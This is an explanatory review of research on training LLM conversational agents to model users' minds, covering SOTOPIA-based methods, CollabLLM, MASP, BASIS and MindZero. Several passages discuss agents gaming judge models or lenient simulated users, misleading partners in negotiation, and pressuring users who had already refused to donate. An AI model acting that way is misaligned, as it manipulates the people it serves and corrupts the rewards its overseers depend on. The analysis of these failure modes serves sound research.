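Even with a perfect answer key, this method rewards only literal theory of mind. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test functional theory of mind. Grading an assistant's reply to a user is harder than grading an answer about a character, because the best reply depends on what happens after the assistant gives it.

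## Rewarding success in conversation

Developers can let an agent hold a whole conversation and reward it for the result, rather than grading its answers about minds. In the server case, the reward could be 1 if the user's program ends up connected. Nobody needs to know what the user believed to assign this reward. The agent has to act well to earn it, so this training targets functional theory of mind.

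However, a single reward at the end does not show which utterances led to success, a problem called credit assignment. If the agent speaks ten times before the program connects, one question about the error message may have contributed most to the result. *SOTOPIA-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) adds that a dubious utterance can sometimes contribute to success, as when a misleading claim helps a negotiator get a better price. The agent also needs someone to talk to, usually a simulator, as with the older voice systems. The simulator is now a language model that plays the other person.

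### Role-play with private goals

Much of this research uses SOTOPIA, a role-play environment that Xuhui Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2023. Two language models play characters who both know the setting but not each other's goals. On each turn, a character can speak, gesture, take a physical action or leave. In one scenario, Donovan wants to persuade his friend Noah to watch a comedy, so he argues for it and offers to buy Noah a bubble tea.

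Another language model, usually GPT-4 or GPT-4o, then scores each character on seven dimensions. These are Donovan's scores in an example that Yu and colleagues showed their human raters:

| Dimension | Range | Donovan |
|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | 9 |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | 9 |
| Knowledge gained | 0 to 10 | 2 |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | 3 |
| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | −1 |
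| Keeping secrets | −10 to 0 | 0 |
| Following social rules | −10 to 0 | 0 |

Researchers mostly compare goal scores on SOTOPIA-hard, the 14 most difficult of the 90 scenarios.

Yu and colleagues describe these conversations as a POMDP in which the partner's goals, beliefs and emotions are hidden. For training, they treat the agent's own goal and the conversation so far as the complete state. The agent therefore keeps no explicit estimate of the hidden state, and any model of its partner has to form in its internal activity.

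### Scoring single utterances

Sotopia-RL, the method of Yu and colleagues, trains Qwen2.5-7B as follows:

1. GPT-4o plays both characters in 100 scenarios and scores each finished conversation.
2. GPT-4o rereads the conversation and rates how much each utterance contributed, from 0 to 1. The utterance's reward is this rating multiplied by the conversation's score. If the goal score is 9 and the rating is 0.5, the reward is 4.5.
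3. GPT-4o does the same for relationship and knowledge. The researchers put the three rewards on a common scale and average them.
4. A reward model learns to predict this average from the utterance and what came before it.
5. The agent imitates GPT-4o's conversations, then trains with GRPO. It writes 16 candidates for the next utterance, and the reward model scores them.

Hindsight was essential in the second step. When GPT-4o rated utterances without seeing the rest of the conversation, the trained agent's goal score was 6.69 instead of 7.81, slightly below that of an agent that had only imitated GPT-4o.

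The researchers also compared ways of dividing the credit, with the imitation-only agent as the partner:

| Reward for each utterance | Goal score on SOTOPIA-hard |
|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 6.76 |
| The conversation's full goal score | 5.61 |
| The full goal score for one chosen utterance, 0 for the rest | 6.64 |
| A share of the goal score, with shares adding up to the whole | 6.74 |
| A separate rating for each utterance, goal only | 7.21 |
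| Separate ratings for goal, relationship and knowledge | 7.81 |

Rewarding every utterance based on the conversation's final result made the agent perform worse than it did without reinforcement learning. Rewarding only the relationship dimension gave a goal score of 7.24, about the same as rewarding only the goal. Being pleasant may persuade simulated partners, or it may just lead the judge to give higher scores.

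With GPT-4o as the partner, the trained agent scored 7.17, compared with 6.97 for GPT-4o itself. Human ratings showed smaller improvements than GPT-4o's ratings did. Four people scored 28 conversations per method without knowing which method had produced them. The full method beat the goal-only version by 0.60 points in GPT-4o's ratings, but by only 0.09 in the human ratings. It beat Sotopia-π, an earlier training method, by 0.97 points in GPT-4o's ratings and 0.48 in the human ratings.

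Yu and colleagues argue that the agent did not exploit its partner or judge, because it beat the imitation-only agent with five different partners and five different judges. But all the judges were language models, which may have similar biases, and the gain was 1.48 points with GPT-4o as the partner but only 0.17 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The trained agent's utterances were also about twice as long as the imitation-only agent's, and its score for keeping secrets across all 90 scenarios fell from −0.09 to −0.61. The researchers did not test it in conversation with people.

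### Dividing credit with Shapley values

Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) object in *SAVOIR* that GPT-4o's ratings have no theoretical basis and reward an utterance for what happened rather than for what it made possible. They use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members, and treat the agent's $n$ utterances as the team members.

To value a subset $S$ of the utterances, they keep only those utterances and the partner's replies to them, simulate the rest of the conversation, and average the resulting scores. This average is $v(S)$. The Shapley value of utterance $i$ is the amount it adds, averaged over every order in which the utterances could join:

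$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $N$ is the set of all the agent's utterances. Suppose that in the server case the assistant first asks for the error message and then explains the missing setting. The simulated conversations have these average scores:

| Utterances kept | Average score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 2 |
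| Question only | 4 |
| Explanation only | 5 |
| Both | 9 |

The question adds 2 points if it joins first (4 − 2) and 4 if it joins second (9 − 5), so its Shapley value is 3. The explanation adds 3 or 5, so its value is 4. The two values sum to 7, the total number of points the two utterances add.

A conversation with 16 utterances has 65,536 subsets, so SAVOIR samples at most 200 of them, simulates two continuations of each, and estimates the values by regression. Some of the shortened conversations may make little sense because the partner's remaining replies come from the full conversation.

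SAVOIR then rescales the values so that the worst utterance in a conversation gets 0 and the best gets 10, even if the conversation failed. In one example, Mia wants to finish a video game before helping Benjamin with a speech. Her closing remark has a Shapley value of 0.3 but receives a reward of 0, while her most concrete offer has a value of 1.5 and receives 10. One reason for using Shapley values was that they add up to the total, but the rescaled rewards do not.

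On SOTOPIA-hard with GPT-4o as the partner, SAVOIR scored 7.18 and Sotopia-RL scored 6.68. But the Sotopia-RL score comes from a rerun by Feng and colleagues, and the original paper reported 7.17, so SAVOIR's advantage may be much smaller. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, simulating continuations without Shapley values gave 6.89, and using Shapley values without simulation gave 6.96. Five expert annotators rated SAVOIR's replies as more strategic, at 4.06 out of 5 compared with 3.41 for Sotopia-RL.

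Reasoning models did worse, with o1 scoring 6.65. Feng and colleagues think this suggests that social intelligence requires different abilities from analytical reasoning. However, SAVOIR, unlike o1, was trained on SOTOPIA conversations. Yu and colleagues mention another trained agent, AMPO, that reasons at length before each utterance and scored 7.50, higher than either of their own methods.

### Meeting the same partner again

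An agent that models its partner should benefit from knowing them longer. In *LIFELONG-SOTOPIA*, Goel and Zhu (2025) put pairs of characters through 40 consecutive episodes. When given full transcripts of earlier episodes as memory, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1 all had declining goal scores over time. The models sometimes confused their current goal with an old one, or themselves with the other character. People who played the same role did well throughout.

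Replacing each transcript with a summary of 200 to 300 words brought GPT-4o and Gemini close to perfect scores. The summaries recorded what the character had learned about the other person and which negotiating tactics had worked. But most episodes required no memory, so an agent could succeed by treating its partner as a stranger each time. When Goel and Zhu added five scenarios that depended on earlier episodes, the models' goal scores fell sharply while people's stayed high.

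These models are old and had no SOTOPIA training. It is unknown whether agents trained with Sotopia-RL or SAVOIR would do better, because neither method was tested over repeated encounters.

### Rewarding a reply for what follows

Sotopia-RL and SAVOIR divide the credit for a finished conversation. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead reward each reply for the conversation it is likely to lead to. GPT-4o-mini plays a user with a goal, such as producing a particular article, and continues the conversation for a turn or two after each candidate reply. The reward for reply $m$ is:

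$$R(m) = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{task success} + \text{engagement} - \text{length penalty}\big]$$

The average is over the simulated continuations. Task success is how closely the result matches a reference article, whether code passes its tests, or whether a mathematical answer is right. Another language model rates engagement.

In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply immediately provides code that also removes common words, which the user did not ask for. Another asks which splitting method the user wants. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the code, but simulating two turns ahead favoured the question, because the user's answer led to a correct function. In the earlier POMDP example, asking was also worthwhile because it improved the next reply, even though it used a turn.

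Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B this way. Its success rate on code was 13.0%, compared with 11.0% when the researchers only told the untrained model to ask questions. On mathematics, the rates were 16.5% and 12.5%. The trained model also learned something about when to ask. In a separate question-answering test, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions and 28% of clear ones, compared with 16% and 10% before training.

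The researchers then had 201 people each write a document with one of three assistants over at least eight turns. With CollabLLM, 56.9% rated the document at least 9 out of 10, compared with 39.3% for the untrained model. This difference appears to be the paper's headline figure of a 17.6% increase in satisfaction. People also finished 10.4% faster than with the untrained model, and 15.6% faster than with the version told to ask questions, which tended to repeat itself. One participant complained that CollabLLM, too, asked for information they had already provided. Participants rated their own documents, so the study does not separate satisfaction from quality, a distinction that matters even more when approval is the reward.

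### Rewards that depend on what the user needs

The help someone needs can change during a conversation. A person in distress may need comfort before they can use advice. *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (Bo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) builds these changing needs into the reward for NeMo, an emotional-support agent.

Their simulator, MindFlow, tracks how pleasant and how intense the user's emotions are, and describes the user's thoughts in words. It assumes that people are most open to advice when their emotions are moderately intense, and gives each simulated user a personal version of this curve. The curve determines the weight of advice, $w_{\text{cog}}$, and the weight of comfort is $w_{\text{emo}} = 1 - w_{\text{cog}}$. NeMo's reward for a reply depends on how much the user's emotional and cognitive scores change over the next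 two simulated turns:

$$r = w_{\text{emo}}\,\Delta_{\text{emo}} + w_{\text{cog}}\,\Delta_{\text{cog}}$$

Suppose a comforting reply raises the emotional score by 6 and the cognitive score by 2, while advice raises them by 2 and 6. If the user is very upset and $w_{\text{emo}}$ is 0.8, comfort gets a reward of 5.2 and advice gets 2.8. If $w_{\text{emo}}$ is 0.2, comfort gets 2.8 and advice gets 5.2. When one score rises and the other falls, NeMo weights them equally. A gain of 8 and a loss of 2 therefore still produce a reward of 3, although Bo and colleagues say equal weighting prevents a gain in one score from making up for harm in the other.

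NeMo averaged 79.1 across the two scores, compared with 66.9 for RLVER, which rewards only emotional improvement, and 58.9 for the untrained model. NeMo's lead over RLVER shrank from 12.2 points to 3.5 with simulated users whose curves differed from those in training. With fixed equal weights, NeMo's average was 74.5. Four annotators preferred NeMo's conversations to RLVER's on most of the qualities they judged, but the users in these conversations were simulated.

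In this system, the simulator explicitly models the user's mind. NeMo has no access to the weights, so it has to infer the user's needs from the conversation or find a rule that works without inferring them. One such rule is to comfort the user first and give advice later. Bo and colleagues suggest that users often benefit more from empathy early on, so this rule might earn much of the reward. Testing NeMo with users who are ready for advice from the start would help show whether it responds to the user or just to the stage of the conversation.

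### Simulated users who are too easy

Simulated users are often more cooperative than real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares them with real customers and describes them as an "easy mode" for agents. The simulated users are wordier and more uniformly polite, and they volunteer more specific information. When GPT-4o played the user, 1.0% of its turns were short, compared with 15.3% of people's.

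A simulated user who politely accepts whatever the assistant says can make a weak agent look good. Restarting the server and reporting success may earn the same rating as finding the missing setting, in which case training doesn't favour the better reply. Training may also teach the agent to depend on cooperation that real users don't provide.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, measured the effect on training. They trained copies of a small Qwen assistant with GRPO and varied only the simulated user. One was a language model told to play a user. Another was the same model after fine-tuning on what real people had typed to chatbots. Two language models judged each conversation, with these average scores out of 100:

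| Assistant's training | Tested with the role-playing user | Tested with the fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5 | 60.9 |
| With the role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 |
| With the fine-tuned user | 88.7 | 82.5 |

Testing only with the role-playing user would make both methods appear to work equally well. Suh and colleagues then had 283 people write with two assistants side by side. The assistant trained with the role-playing user won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained one, not a detectable improvement. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user won 58.1%.

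Giving the role-playing user real opening messages and varied personalities helped on an automatic test, but not enough to match the fine-tuned user. A larger model for the role-playing user made no significant difference, whereas a larger fine-tuned user produced a better assistant. A more capable model may write more fluently without behaving more like a real user.

CollabLLM did well with real people even though a model played the user during training, so lenient simulated users do not always ruin training. Its reward depended partly on reference articles, code tests and known answers, which a polite user cannot influence. This may explain why the two studies got different results, but they also used different assistants and training methods.

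Simulated users may also give in too easily when an agent pressures them. *UserLM-R1* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulator to resist. Before each reply, the simulator works out what the agent is trying to do, reviews its own concerns, plans a response, and updates its levels of trust, emotion, patience and participation. It is partly rewarded for spotting manipulation and pushing back. The researchers tested it on 220 cases involving 11 tactics, such as false urgency and appeals to sunk costs. GPT-4o scored the larger version of the simulator 76.6 out of 100, compared with 60.2 for the best competitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

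UserLM-R1's advantage over DeepSeek-R1 disappeared in ordinary conversations, where it scored 73.5 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 73.6. Human evaluators preferred UserLM-R1 in 44 conversations and DeepSeek-R1 in 48, with 28 ties. Zhang and colleagues report that sales and hiring agents trained with UserLM-R1 did better than those trained with DeepSeek-R1, especially with demanding users. But rewarding a simulated user for resisting persuasion does not guarantee that it behaves realistically, since real people are sometimes persuaded. The study also used only Chinese conversations.

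### Does success require a model of the partner?

Modelling a partner is more useful when partners differ more. With the rewards assumed earlier for the server case, asking first beats always explaining when half the simulated users are mistaken about the server. When 95% are mistaken, always explaining does better, earning 9.4 on average against 8.7 for asking first. Training with very similar users therefore favours a fixed reply over finding out what each user believes.

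A good negotiating move may not require a model of the partner. In one conversation that Feng and colleagues analyse, Benjamin is selling an item tracker for $20 and privately wants more than $17.30. Donovan offers $14. Benjamin sympathises, praises the tracker and suggests $17.50. They call this an expert-level response, but Benjamin could have made it without any idea what Donovan was willing to pay.

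The studies with real people are the best evidence that rewarding success teaches an agent more than which phrases suit a simulator and a judge. People preferred CollabLLM and the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user. CollabLLM also asked for clarification more often when a question was ambiguous, so its response depended on what information was missing. An agent can have these useful conversational skills without inferring what a particular person believes.

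A more direct test would keep the user's latest message the same and change only what the earlier conversation reveals about their beliefs. For example, two users could both write "Please restart the server", one after saying that it has crashed and the other after saying that it needs to load a new configuration. An agent that models its user should explain the fault only to the first. None of these studies ran such a test. Some researchers have instead begun to reward agents directly for what they infer about their partner.

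## Rewarding an accurate picture of the user

In the server case, developers could give the assistant two rewards, one if the user's program ends up connected and one for correctly inferring that the user thinks the server is down. The second reward could come at every turn instead of only at the end. It would also encourage the assistant to find out what this user believes rather than give the reply that suits most users. But developers rarely know what a real user believes, so most methods of this kind let a language model supply the answer.

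### How MASP works

*Stop Training Against Soft Users* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Mentalized Adversarial Self-Play (MASP), which trains small Qwen3 models for conversations with a goal, such as persuading someone to donate to charity. MASP describes the user's state of mind at each turn with three short texts and three numbers. The texts describe what the user believes, wants and intends (a belief-desire-intention description). The numbers are receptivity and confidence, each from 0 to 1, and valence (how pleasant the user's feelings are), from −1 to 1.

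Training goes as follows:

1. GPT-4o reads the beginnings of existing conversations and writes down the six items for each.
2. A network called the teacher learns to predict these labels from the conversation, the task and the user's profile, if there is one. The researchers then freeze it and treat its output as the user's true state.
3. A second network, the student, learns to predict the teacher's output from the conversation alone. The agent sees only the student's estimate, as a short text in its prompt.
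4. The agent and a simulated user learn to imitate human conversations, then take turns training against each other with GRPO. After each round, the student learns from the new conversations too.

The researchers also write a target state for each task. For charity persuasion, the target user trusts Save the Children, wants to help and intends to donate now, with a receptivity of 1.0, a confidence of 0.8 and a valence of 0.5. Some users start much closer to the target than others, so the agent earns its reward for how far they move towards it, not for how close they are. If $z_0$ is the user's state at the start, $z_t$ the state now and $z^{*}$ the target, progress is, leaving out the weights on the different items:

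$$s_t = \frac{(z_t - z_0) \cdot (z^{*} - z_0)}{(z^{*} - z_0) \cdot (z^{*} - z_0)}$$

Suppose the state consisted only of receptivity and confidence. A user starts at (0.2, 0.4), the target is (0.8, 0.8), and the user is now at (0.5, 0.5). The user has moved by (0.3, 0.1), and the whole way to the target is (0.6, 0.4), so:

$$s_t = \frac{0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.4}{0.6^2 + 0.4^2} = \frac{0.22}{0.52} \approx 0.42$$

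If the next reply moves the user to (0.6, 0.6), progress rises by another 0.19, which is the reply's reward. These rewards add up to the final progress over a conversation, so each reply is credited for its own contribution. However, the formula does not count movement at right angles to the target's direction. A user at (1.0, 0.5) has a progress of exactly 1, the same as a user at the target, despite being much less confident.

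The agent's full reward subtracts a penalty for misreading the user, where $\hat{z}_t$ is the student's estimate and $\Delta s_t$ is the change in progress:

$$r_t = \Delta s_t - 0.25 \, \lVert \hat{z}_t - z_t \rVert^2$$

If the student estimated (0.7, 0.5) before the reply and the teacher's answer was (0.5, 0.5), the squared error is 0.04. The penalty is then 0.01, and the reward falls from 0.19 to 0.18.

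The simulated user's reward is the negative of the agent's progress. In charity persuasion, the user also gains 0.5 if a judge considers its reply rational and loses 0.5 if not. The aim is a user who resists weak arguments and yields to good ones, unlike the overly cooperative simulated users described earlier. In the other three tasks, the judge's verdict has zero weight, so the user is rewarded just for resisting. Only a penalty for drifting away from the imitation-trained version limits this resistance.

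### What the penalty can teach

The penalty has a more indirect effect than Liu and colleagues describe when they say it makes the agent optimize how well it understands the user. The student estimates the user's state, and it learns by imitating the teacher, not from the agent's reward. It makes each turn's estimate before the agent chooses a reply. The penalty can therefore only teach the agent to say things that make the user's later states easier for the student to estimate. The agent could do this by asking good questions or by keeping the conversation predictable.

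The weights left out above make the reward depend almost entirely on three numbers: receptivity, confidence and valence. Each of the three texts becomes a vector of length 1, so a wrong text can add at most 4 to the squared error, and all three can add at most 12. The published formula divides this by three times the number of dimensions in each vector. For Qwen3-0.6B, which uses 1,024 dimensions, the maximum is 12 / 3,072, or about 0.004. An error of 0.2 in receptivity alone adds 0.04, about ten times as much. An agent whose student got the user's beliefs, desires and intentions completely wrong would lose almost no reward if the three numbers were right. The same weights apply to progress.

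### What MASP achieved

Liu and colleagues compared MASP with supervised fine-tuning and with a planner-only version, which used the same fixed routines for guiding the conversation but no adversarial self-play. These are the success rates of the four-billion-parameter models with the harder simulated users:

| Task | Supervised fine-tuning | Planner only | MASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity persuasion | 0.576 | 0.616 | 0.788 |
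| Emotional support | 0.390 | 0.980 | 1.000 |
| Price negotiation | 0.558 | 0.315 | 0.621 |
| Empathetic dialogue | 0.022 | 0.037 | 0.072 |

The charity result is the most informative, with 78 successes in 99 conversations compared with 57 and 61. Emotional support leaves almost no room to improve on the planner, and every method nearly always fails in empathetic dialogue. Both results are largely due to how the researchers defined success. In emotional support, the user only had to feel somewhat better, while empathetic dialogue required the problem to be resolved. When the smaller MASP model talked to the harder users in emotional support, 194 of its 195 successes were cases where the user felt only somewhat better.

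Adversarial training did not always make the user harder to deal with. In emotional support, MASP and the planner both did slightly better against the adversarial user than against the one that only imitated people. In price negotiation, the adversarial seller accepted more deals that favoured the buyer, so the researchers counted the imitating seller as harder. These are two of the three tasks in which the user was not rewarded for being rational.

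Liu and colleagues also report a stricter measure, which counts a success only if the judge found about 85% or more of the user's replies up to that point rational. By this measure, MASP scored 0.566 in charity persuasion, supervised fine-tuning 0.455 and the planner 0.384. The difference between MASP and supervised fine-tuning could be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.02 to 0.24.

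No experiment removes only the penalty for misreading the user, so its contribution is unknown. The experiments do show how much the fixed routines contributed. One routine establishes the topic and the user's attitude before the agent asks for anything, and another helps it close the conversation with a request. The success rates with the harder users in charity persuasion were:

| | Without the routines | With the routines |
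|---|---|---|
| Without adversarial self-play | 0.576 | 0.616 |
| With adversarial self-play | 0.626 | 0.788 |

Without the routines, self-play raised the success rate by only five percentage points and lowered the stricter measure from 0.455 to 0.394. The gain is uncertain because the fine-tuned model sampled its replies more randomly than the others. Most of MASP's advantage therefore came from combining self-play with routines the researchers designed for this task.

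The failures suggest that a reading of the user did not always guide the agent's behaviour. In 20 of MASP's 21 failed conversations, the user refused at least three times, and in ten the agent kept pressuring them. Some users had already said they could not afford to donate. The teacher rated these users' receptivity at 0.19 on average by the end, compared with 0.71 in successful conversations, so there was a signal to stop or change approach.

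### Scoring the belief and the solution separately

Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, study cases much like the server one. They first had software experts read 100 real conversations between developers and coding agents. In 47 of them, the developer's instruction was incomplete, incorrect or both. The experts traced 42 of these problems to what the developer had seen, assumed or preferred. The agents recognised the problem and acted on it in only nine of the 47.

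The BASIS benchmark contains 390 invented cases in which the user's request rests on a mistaken belief. The model has to say what the user believes, describe the relevant parts of the user's background (the profile), and propose a solution. Another model grades each answer against a checklist. Ruan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 6,522 similar cases, using this reward:

$$r = 0.1\, r_{\text{format}} + 0.25\, r_{\text{belief}} + 0.25\, r_{\text{profile}} + 0.4\, r_{\text{solution}}$$

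If each part of the reward ranges from 0 to 1, a reply in the right format that describes the user perfectly but doesn't solve the problem earns 0.6. One that solves the problem but says nothing correct about the user earns 0.5. A model can therefore earn reward for inferring things about the user correctly even when this doesn't help it solve the problem.

The scores below are averages over four areas (software, personal preferences, culture and education), out of 100:

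| | No conversation, before training | No conversation, after training | Ten turns, before training | Ten turns, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 27.9 | 31.5 | 34.5 | 45.4 |
| Profile | 11.3 | 13.1 | 18.7 | 23.2 |
| Solution | 11.1 | 15.1 | 31.6 | 41.1 |

The gains were larger when the model could read ten turns of conversation, so it had learned to use evidence that builds up over time. Its solutions to the culture cases improved by nine points with ten turns, although the training data included no such cases. But these results compare one model before and after training, and a model trained only on the solution reward might have improved just as much.

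In one example, a developer's main application connects to its database, but a command-line tool fails with a certificate error. The developer thinks the tool is looking for the certificate in the wrong place and asks for a change to the file paths, but the tool never receives the certificate settings. The model described the developer's belief correctly before and after training. It initially accepted the belief and changed the paths, but after training it pointed out the missing settings. In this case, training improved what the model did with the belief, not its ability to infer it. The researchers picked the example for its clear contrast, so it doesn't show how often training has this effect.

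Prompting experiments give better evidence that thinking about the user helps. GPT-5.6 Sol's solutions scored an average of 24.4 when it was told only to help, 26.0 when it was told to reason step by step, and 37.5 when it was told to infer the user's beliefs and background first. Giving models the correct belief and background generally improved their solutions further, while giving them another user's made the solutions worse.

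All this depends on the user always being wrong in BASIS, which isn't true of real conversations. The model can therefore use the user's belief to rule out an explanation. For the same reason, training may reward the shortcut described earlier, always contradicting the user. In the experts' sample of real conversations, 53 of the 100 instructions were complete and correct. Training and testing on a similar mix would show whether the model can distinguish users who are wrong from users who are right.

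### Paying for curiosity

An agent can also earn a reward for learning about the user during the conversation. *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds a curiosity reward at every turn to the usual reward at the end of the conversation. The curiosity reward depends on how much the agent's estimate of the user's type improves after its latest action. In one task, the agent is a health advisor that must question a simulated user and then recommend the right kind of exercise. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised its success rate from 54% to 68.5%, and the curiosity reward raised it further.

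The effect of such a reward depends on how developers measure improvement. In the server case, the user's request raised the probability the agent assigned to the user having a false belief from 0.5 to 0.86. This lowered the agent's uncertainty, measured as entropy, from 1 bit to 0.59, so a reward for reduced uncertainty would be 0.41. The agent would get the same reward if the user actually knew that the server was running, even though it had become more confident in a mistake. A reward for the change in the probability of the true state would be +0.36 if the user had the false belief and −0.36 if the user did not. But this reward requires knowing the true state, which is easy only for a simulated user with a written profile.

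Rewarding curiosity too much can also make an agent worse. With the rewards assumed earlier, explaining the fault after the request is worth about 8.3, and asking first is worth about 8.1. Asking would remove the remaining 0.59 bits of uncertainty. If each bit earned one extra point and explaining revealed nothing, asking would be worth 8.7. The assistant would then ask first, even though explaining is worth more under the original rewards.

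The same idea can guide an agent without training its weights. In *User-Aware Active Knowledge Acquisition for Emotional Support Dialogue*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) have the agent keep several hypotheses about what a distressed user needs. For each possible reply, a simulator predicts how users with each need would respond. The more these predictions differ, the more the agent can learn about the user's need from the real response. While building a memory of useful strategies, the agent prefers replies that would teach it more about the user and that its memory does not already support. Later it relies mostly on the memory, but still gives some extra weight to replies it can learn from.

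### Useful hypotheses and accurate ones

In *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents*, Hwang, Yin and colleagues (2025) select hypotheses about mental states by how well the resulting conversations go, without checking whether the hypotheses are accurate. Their agent, ToMA, writes two hypotheses about what it and its partner think and feel, and two possible utterances for each. A simulation continues the conversation for up to four turns from each utterance, and another model scores how well both characters achieved their goals. The researchers keep the pairs of hypotheses and utterances with an average score of at least 9 out of 10, or the best pair if none reaches 9. They then train the agent to imitate these pairs by supervised fine-tuning.

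This procedure does not check whether a hypothesis is true. Suppose the agent and a friend are camping with one blanket, and the agent guesses that the friend is cold. It offers to take turns with the blanket, and both reach their goals. The hypothesis goes into the training data even if the friend was warm and only wanted to be treated fairly.

ToMA nevertheless did better at reaching goals on SOTOPIA's hard scenarios. The scores are averages for two copies of the same model talking to each other:

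| Version | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 4.96 | 5.26 | 4.22 |
| Untrained, writes hypotheses first | 5.27 | 5.86 | 4.80 |
| Trained on utterances only | 5.23 | 5.70 | 4.85 |
| Trained on hypotheses only | 5.42 | 6.30 | 5.06 |
| Trained on both (ToMA) | 5.88 | 6.32 | 5.68 |

For the seven-billion-parameter model, training on hypotheses alone did almost as well as training on both. Writing about mental states clearly helped, but it also let the agent reason before speaking. In the workplace study described earlier, notes of any kind produced most of the improvement, and the ToMA comparison includes no agent that writes notes about something other than mental states. Some of ToMA's gains also went to its partners. When the smallest ToMA model talked to untrained partners, it did better at reaching its own goal than the untrained version with hypotheses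 in only two of four pairings. This is unsurprising because the researchers selected the training data by the average of both characters' scores.

An experiment by Xia, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Intentions in Socially Intelligent LLM Agents*, comes closer to measuring what accuracy is worth. GPT-4o lists three to five intentions that the partner might have and updates their probabilities with Bayes' rule after each utterance, a small version of the state estimate described earlier. A Qwen2.5-7B agent reads these probabilities and decides what to say. If they are spread out, its prompt encourages it to ask questions. If one intention stands out, the agent pursues its goal more directly. There is no training. In a further condition, the researchers simply told the agent its partner's true intention:

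| Agent | Goal, all scenarios | Overall, all scenarios | Goal, hard scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information about intentions | 6.71 | 3.13 | 5.90 |
| Estimated probabilities | 7.32 | 3.45 | 5.93 |
| True intention | 7.62 | 3.38 | 6.14 |

The agent given its partner's true intention scored higher on reaching the goal, but the agent given estimates scored higher overall. Xia and colleagues conclude that uncertainty made the second agent more adaptable. A simpler explanation may be that the overall score includes how much the agent learns from the conversation, and an agent already given its partner's intention has less to learn and less reason to ask. The estimates may also have helped partly because they came from GPT-4o, a stronger model than the one holding the conversation. On the hard scenarios, even perfect information raised the goal score by only 0.24 points. For a small model,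 a reward for accuracy may have little effect on success unless the model also learns to use the information.

### Who knows what the user believes?

In MASP, an accurate estimate is one that agrees with the teacher, and the teacher learned from GPT-4o. If GPT-4o mislabels polite hesitation as interest, the teacher and the student will learn the same mistake, and the reward will not penalize it. The teacher also reads the agent's own lines, so an agent might earn credit for progress by writing "I'm glad we agree" instead of changing the user's mind.

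Liu and colleagues had people check 160 of GPT-4o's labels. The checkers rated its descriptions of beliefs, desires and intentions about 4.6 out of 5 on average, and their own estimates of the three numbers correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.79 to 0.84. GPT-4o evidently interprets these conversations much as people do. But the checkers read the same transcripts as GPT-4o, so they could agree with it and both be wrong about the speaker. And the reward uses the teacher's estimates, which this check did not cover.

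Developers can avoid disputed labels by inventing the user. In BASIS, a language model first writes a belief and then a conversation that fits it, so the label is correct by design, as with Jackson's belief about the corn. MASP's prompt for its simulated user also specifies the user's state of mind. It is still unclear whether real people with the same beliefs would write the same things.

Another approach uses what people do as the evidence. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, reward a model for hypotheses that would explain a person's observed actions, without any labels. The model proposes several hypotheses $m_i$ and gives each a probability $q_i$. If $a$ stands for the observed actions, the reward is:

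$$R = \sum_i q_i \log\big[P(a \mid m_i)\,P(m_i)\big] - \sum_i q_i \log q_i$$

The first sum favours plausible hypotheses that make the actions likely, and the second part favours spreading probability across several of them. Both can be calculated without knowing what the user actually believes. In the server case, a user with the false belief asks for a restart with probability 0.6 and a user without it with probability 0.1, and both kinds of user are equally common. Giving each hypothesis a probability of 0.5 then earns −1.41, and being certain that the user has the false belief earns −1.20. The reward is highest, at −1.05, when the false belief has a probability of 0.86, which is the value Bayes' rule gives.

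The researchers tested this on household tasks such as setting a table. A four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model watched what a person did, inferred the goal and fetched things to help. Its help made 12 human participants 2.6% faster before training and 19.7% faster afterwards. Gemini 3 Flash made them 23.4% faster, but the difference from the trained model was not significant. In tests with simulated people, removing the second part of the reward, which encouraged the model to keep several hypotheses open, cut the speedup from 19.1% to 5.2%.

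However, MindZero still needs probabilities like the 0.6 and the 0.1. In the household tasks, a language model estimated how likely each action was, so MindZero's inferences would still be wrong if that model misjudged how people act. Conversation is harder, because people with very different beliefs can type the same sentence. But the approach lets developers test such estimates against what real users go on to do.

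Human data could replace the labels. Researchers could ask users what they are thinking during the conversation, which would rely less on memory than asking afterwards, though the question may itself change what they think. The answers would be in free text, which is hard to compare with a model's description. Yadav and colleagues have a rubric for comparing a model's inference with a human's. It scores separately whether the two make the same claim, point to the same cause in the conversation and are equally specific. For charity persuasion, researchers could compare a person's estimated intention to donate with whether they then donated.

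Researchers could also create the beliefs themselves, as the Sally-Anne test does. They could give volunteers a program that cannot connect, show only half of them a page confirming that the server is running, and record how each group asks for help. The requests would be in real people's words, and the researchers would have good grounds for saying who thought the server was down. This would be slow and expensive, and would cover only the misconceptions the researchers had planned. But even a few hundred such conversations could show whether estimates that match GPT-4o's also match what users believe.

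## When the reward is the user's approval

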